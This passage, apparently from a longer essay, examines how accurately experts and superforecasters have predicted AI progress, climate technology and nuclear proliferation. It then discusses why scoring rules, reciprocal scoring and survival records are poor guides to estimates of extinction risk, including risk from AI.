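For the Olympiad result, which also settled the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the logarithmic scores are 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters. The four results are hardly independent, because they all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If we treat them as a single piece of evidence of average strength, it favours the experts' view of AI by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

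On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

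Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

Individual participants didn't beat two very simple methods, though, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change method but not the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison is good evidence for starting from a trend, but weaker evidence that a trend line would have predicted the AI results, because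 it covers all subjects together.

Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates for 2100. The most accurate group was not consistently more or less worried than the others, so these scores don't help a reader choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

A near-zero correlation doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of accuracy and only a few of them were about AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also noted that in another contest, some consistently strong performers gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. But the reader admitted that they might be seeing what they wanted to see, and had picked out only a handful of names.

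More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions cover the arrival of advanced AI, American spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the share of the American economy from software and information services. Some concern global temperature, clean energy, deadly epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

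The answers will show whether people who forecast accurately over eight years have different views on extinction from people who forecast accurately over two years. They will also give forecasters more AI questions to learn from, but they won't show directly who was right about 2100.

### Ten years and longer

Longer records are rare. Muehlhauser searched for them, and explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* why he learned so little. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, somebody predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it's unclear whether a chess computer or a program that passed an IQ test would count. Other forecasts are precise but refer to statistics that nobody collected. Most old forecasters didn't say how confident they were, and hardly any study compared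 their forecasts with a simple baseline or checked the outcomes when the forecasts came due.

Most of the questions in the research that made superforecasters famous resolved within six months. About a year ahead, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance on one measure, while superforecasters still did well and were about as accurate as they had been at four months. This suggests that superforecasters' accuracy declines slowly, but 2100 is much further away, so these results don't show how well they can forecast that far ahead.

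*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has the best long record. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

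The specialists did well on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. They also beat a rule that gave every country the actual average rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. Specialists were wrong 23% of the time when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, compared with 45% for generalists. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

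Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, and accuracy fell faster with time than it did for forecasts about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two topics may differ because physics limits who can build a bomb, while there is no comparable theory for predicting when a province will secede. By that explanation, AI would be hard to classify, because there are measurable trends in capability but no tested theory of what very capable systems will do to the world.

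The study shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead are better than guesses, but not much more. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI capability changes fast.

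He found one useful check that doesn't require waiting. If the risk of an event is steady and a forecaster gives it a 20% chance within 5 years, the chance within 25 years should be

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%.

Most people's later forecasts were too low by this standard. The nuclear specialists came closest to it and were also the most accurate. Anyone can apply the same check to forecasts of extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100. It can show that the numbers are inconsistent, but not that they are correct. It also assumes a steady risk, which people who expect a sudden danger from superintelligence would reject.

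### One war that didn't happen

In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists have the better record. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the logarithmic scores would have been if history had gone differently.

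| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking, under the Brier score as well. We can't tell from the absence of war whether the specialists understood the danger better or everyone was lucky. The true risk might have been 5% a year or practically nothing.

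Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record can hide exaggerated fears of rare events. The nuclear example shows that it can also hide complacency, because a forecaster who dismisses a rare danger will look better than a worried one in almost every year until the danger arrives. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes complacency more heavily, although any scoring rule can do so only after the event.

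### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Regular surveys give forecasters a track record on AI itself. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute publicly launched a three-year panel of 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions about once a month. The first round had taken place that summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, which covered AI's overall effect on society, the arrival of artificial general intelligence and near-term progress in METR's time horizons. For the first time, the institute also repeated a question from the first round to show how the answers have changed.

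The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth round, which asked about the use of AI in AI research because some experts believe it will cause an explosion of capabilities. Researchers can grade forecasts of time horizons fairly soon, provided METR can still measure the strongest systems. Forecasts of AI's effect on society will take much longer to grade, and a panellist who predicts time horizons well could still be wrong about those effects.

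Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but some later forecasters overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research within a few years, and in one of its two endings the resulting systems kill almost everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

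At that rate, the developments the scenario places between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would take until about the middle of 2029. An error of a year and a half would be modest for a forecast that many people had considered wildly fast. But the calculation assumes a constant pace, while in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development.

The grades also varied widely around the average. One of the graders, replying on the blog Second Thoughts, wrote that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and had pulled further ahead since the grading. The forecasts did worst on how much AI speeds up research. In a discussion of the grades, the AI Futures Project attributes this partly to a mistake about the starting point. A METR study published after the scenario found that AI tools slowed programmers down, so the graders lowered their estimate of what AI was contributing in early 2025. They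 think the grade may therefore be too harsh, but say nobody has good measurements.

Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for making forecasts that could be proved wrong and for publishing a mediocre grade. But they chose the measures and graded their own work, so an independent grader using other measures could reach a different percentage.

### Right about capability, untested on the outcome

None of these grades applies to the part of *AI 2027* in which people die. The logarithmic score makes the separation exact. The probability that AI reaches some level C and that catastrophe follows is

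P(C) × P(catastrophe | C),

and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The score for the whole forecast is therefore the score for capability plus the score for what happens next.

Suppose two people each gave AI a 50% chance of reaching level C by 2030, but one thinks catastrophe would then be 90% likely and the other thinks 1%. If AI reaches C, both get a log score of 0.69, where lower is better. Even a perfect record on capability would support their views on catastrophe equally until it is known whether catastrophe follows. If it does, the pessimist's score rises by 0.11 and the optimist's by 4.61. If it doesn't, the pessimist's rises by 2.30 and the optimist's by 0.01.

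The same separation applies to forecasts of when AI will match people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who considers benchmarks a poor guide can expect high scores and still think human-level machines are far off. Epoch calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues' company. A year of benchmark results can't settle the disagreement, since both sides could predict those results correctly.

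Still, a person who foresaw the last five years of AI probably understands something about the technology, and that understanding might extend to its dangers, so it is reasonable to read their arguments first. But a good record of predicting capability should change our beliefs about catastrophe only slightly, because the tournament showed no sign that accurate forecasters agree about it, and because many of the relevant facts concern governments, companies and war.

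### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters who won't be scored until 2100 have little reason to try hard. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as badly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find.

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers pay forecasters within weeks, without waiting for the outcome. Organisers ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, and pay them according to how close they come. Suppose you have to guess the median estimate of a separate group of capable, hard-working people. If you can't talk to them and you expect them to get close to the truth, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate of the truth, so you have a reason to work on the question now.

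In a study of the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament used a version of it. The people there who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

That finding may be weaker evidence for the optimists than it looks, because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone who assumes this and whose own estimate is near the median will predict the median well without knowing anything special about the risk. Most estimates in the tournament were low and a minority were very high, so those far from the median were mostly worried people.

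Narayanan and Kapoor identify a deeper weakness in the method, which assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. There is little evidence about extinction, so more effort may not help, and the first tournament's published medians now provide an easier way. If everyone remembers that AI experts said 3%, a participant in the next tournament who wants the prize should answer close to 3%, even if careful work would lead to an estimate of 0.01% or 30%.

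Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates. If everyone does this by staying close to an earlier median, the estimates will converge and the new median will seem to confirm the old one, although nobody has learned anything. The method can remove careless errors that differ from person to person, but it can't detect an error that everybody shares, and the argument about AI risk is largely about whether such an error exists.

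### When nobody is left to keep score

Scoring rules have the same trouble with extinction as the betting markets on the five worlds, because nobody would be left to settle the forecast. An ordinary scoring rule rewards honesty by charging forecasters in both cases, when the event happens and when it doesn't. With extinction, only survivors ever pay. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier penalty that a forecaster will actually live to receive is

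(1 − p) × f²,

which is smallest when f is zero, whatever p is. The same is true of the logarithmic score. Its infinite penalty for saying 0% will never reach a person who wrongly ruled out extinction.

This reverses the incentive that worried Narayanan and Kapoor. A cautious forecaster has a reason to avoid very low probabilities for rare events that leave survivors, but someone who cares only about the score should always give extinction a probability of zero. People who give higher figures must have other reasons, such as honesty, reputation or a wish to influence policy, which a scoring rule does not control.

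Organisers can ask about smaller disasters instead. One question in the tournament was about the death of 10% of humanity, which would leave plenty of people to settle the question. But the answer would be weak evidence about extinction if the causes differ. It may be, for example, that a war could kill a tenth of humanity but only a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone.

Forecasts of very unlikely events are also hard to collect. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that researchers don't know how to elicit such forecasts and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He thinks they are still worth recording, so that people can at least see how their beliefs compare and change.

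### Whether survival so far misleads us

Someone who forecasts extinction can lose credibility as years pass without it. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 10% every year and another puts it at 0.1%, the first implies a 35% chance of surviving ten years and the second a 99% chance. Surviving that long favours the second forecast by a factor of 2.8. The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who expects the danger to begin only with superintelligence, because surviving the years before it arrives isn't evidence against that belief.

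Some philosophers and scientists, including Bostrom, doubt that life's long survival on Earth is any evidence that disasters are rare. However dangerous the past was, only people on planets where life survived can look back at it, so their histories will always look fairly safe. On this view, estimates of risk based on history may be far too low. These writers use the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that would have left nobody to observe them.

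An imaginary example shows what is right and wrong about this. It has 1,000 high-risk planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge disaster, and 1,000 low-risk planets, each with a 10% chance. Each disaster has a 50% chance of ending all life on its planet.

| | High-risk planets | Low-risk planets |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 500 | 900 |
| Disaster, but life survives | 250 | 50 |
| Disaster ends life | 250 | 50 |

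Only a third of the high-risk planets where life survives (250 of 750) have had a disaster. The true rate was a half, so the survivors' history understates the danger. But life also survives on fewer high-risk planets than low-risk ones, so a survivor is less likely to live on a high-risk planet.

These effects cancel. Suppose you live on one of the 2,000 planets and find no disaster in its past. That is true of 500 high-risk planets and 900 low-risk ones, so the chance that yours is high-risk is 500/1,400, or 36%. The ordinary use of the historical record ignores survival and compares only the chance of seeing no disaster on each kind of planet, 50% against 90%. This also gives the correct answer of 36%.

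The cancellation works only if we treat our own survival as evidence. Someone who objects that we couldn't have observed anything else would use only the surviving planets' histories and get 41%. If disasters always ended life, that person would learn nothing from a clean record and would stay at 50%, while the full count would still give 36%.

Counting survival as evidence seems right. If fifty trained marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, because that explains the survival much better than fifty accidents do. This holds even though the prisoner could never have observed being dead.

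Historical rates of asteroid strikes and giant eruptions therefore don't need a special upward correction. The dispute changes very little for AI, because nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence and there is no record of survival to correct.
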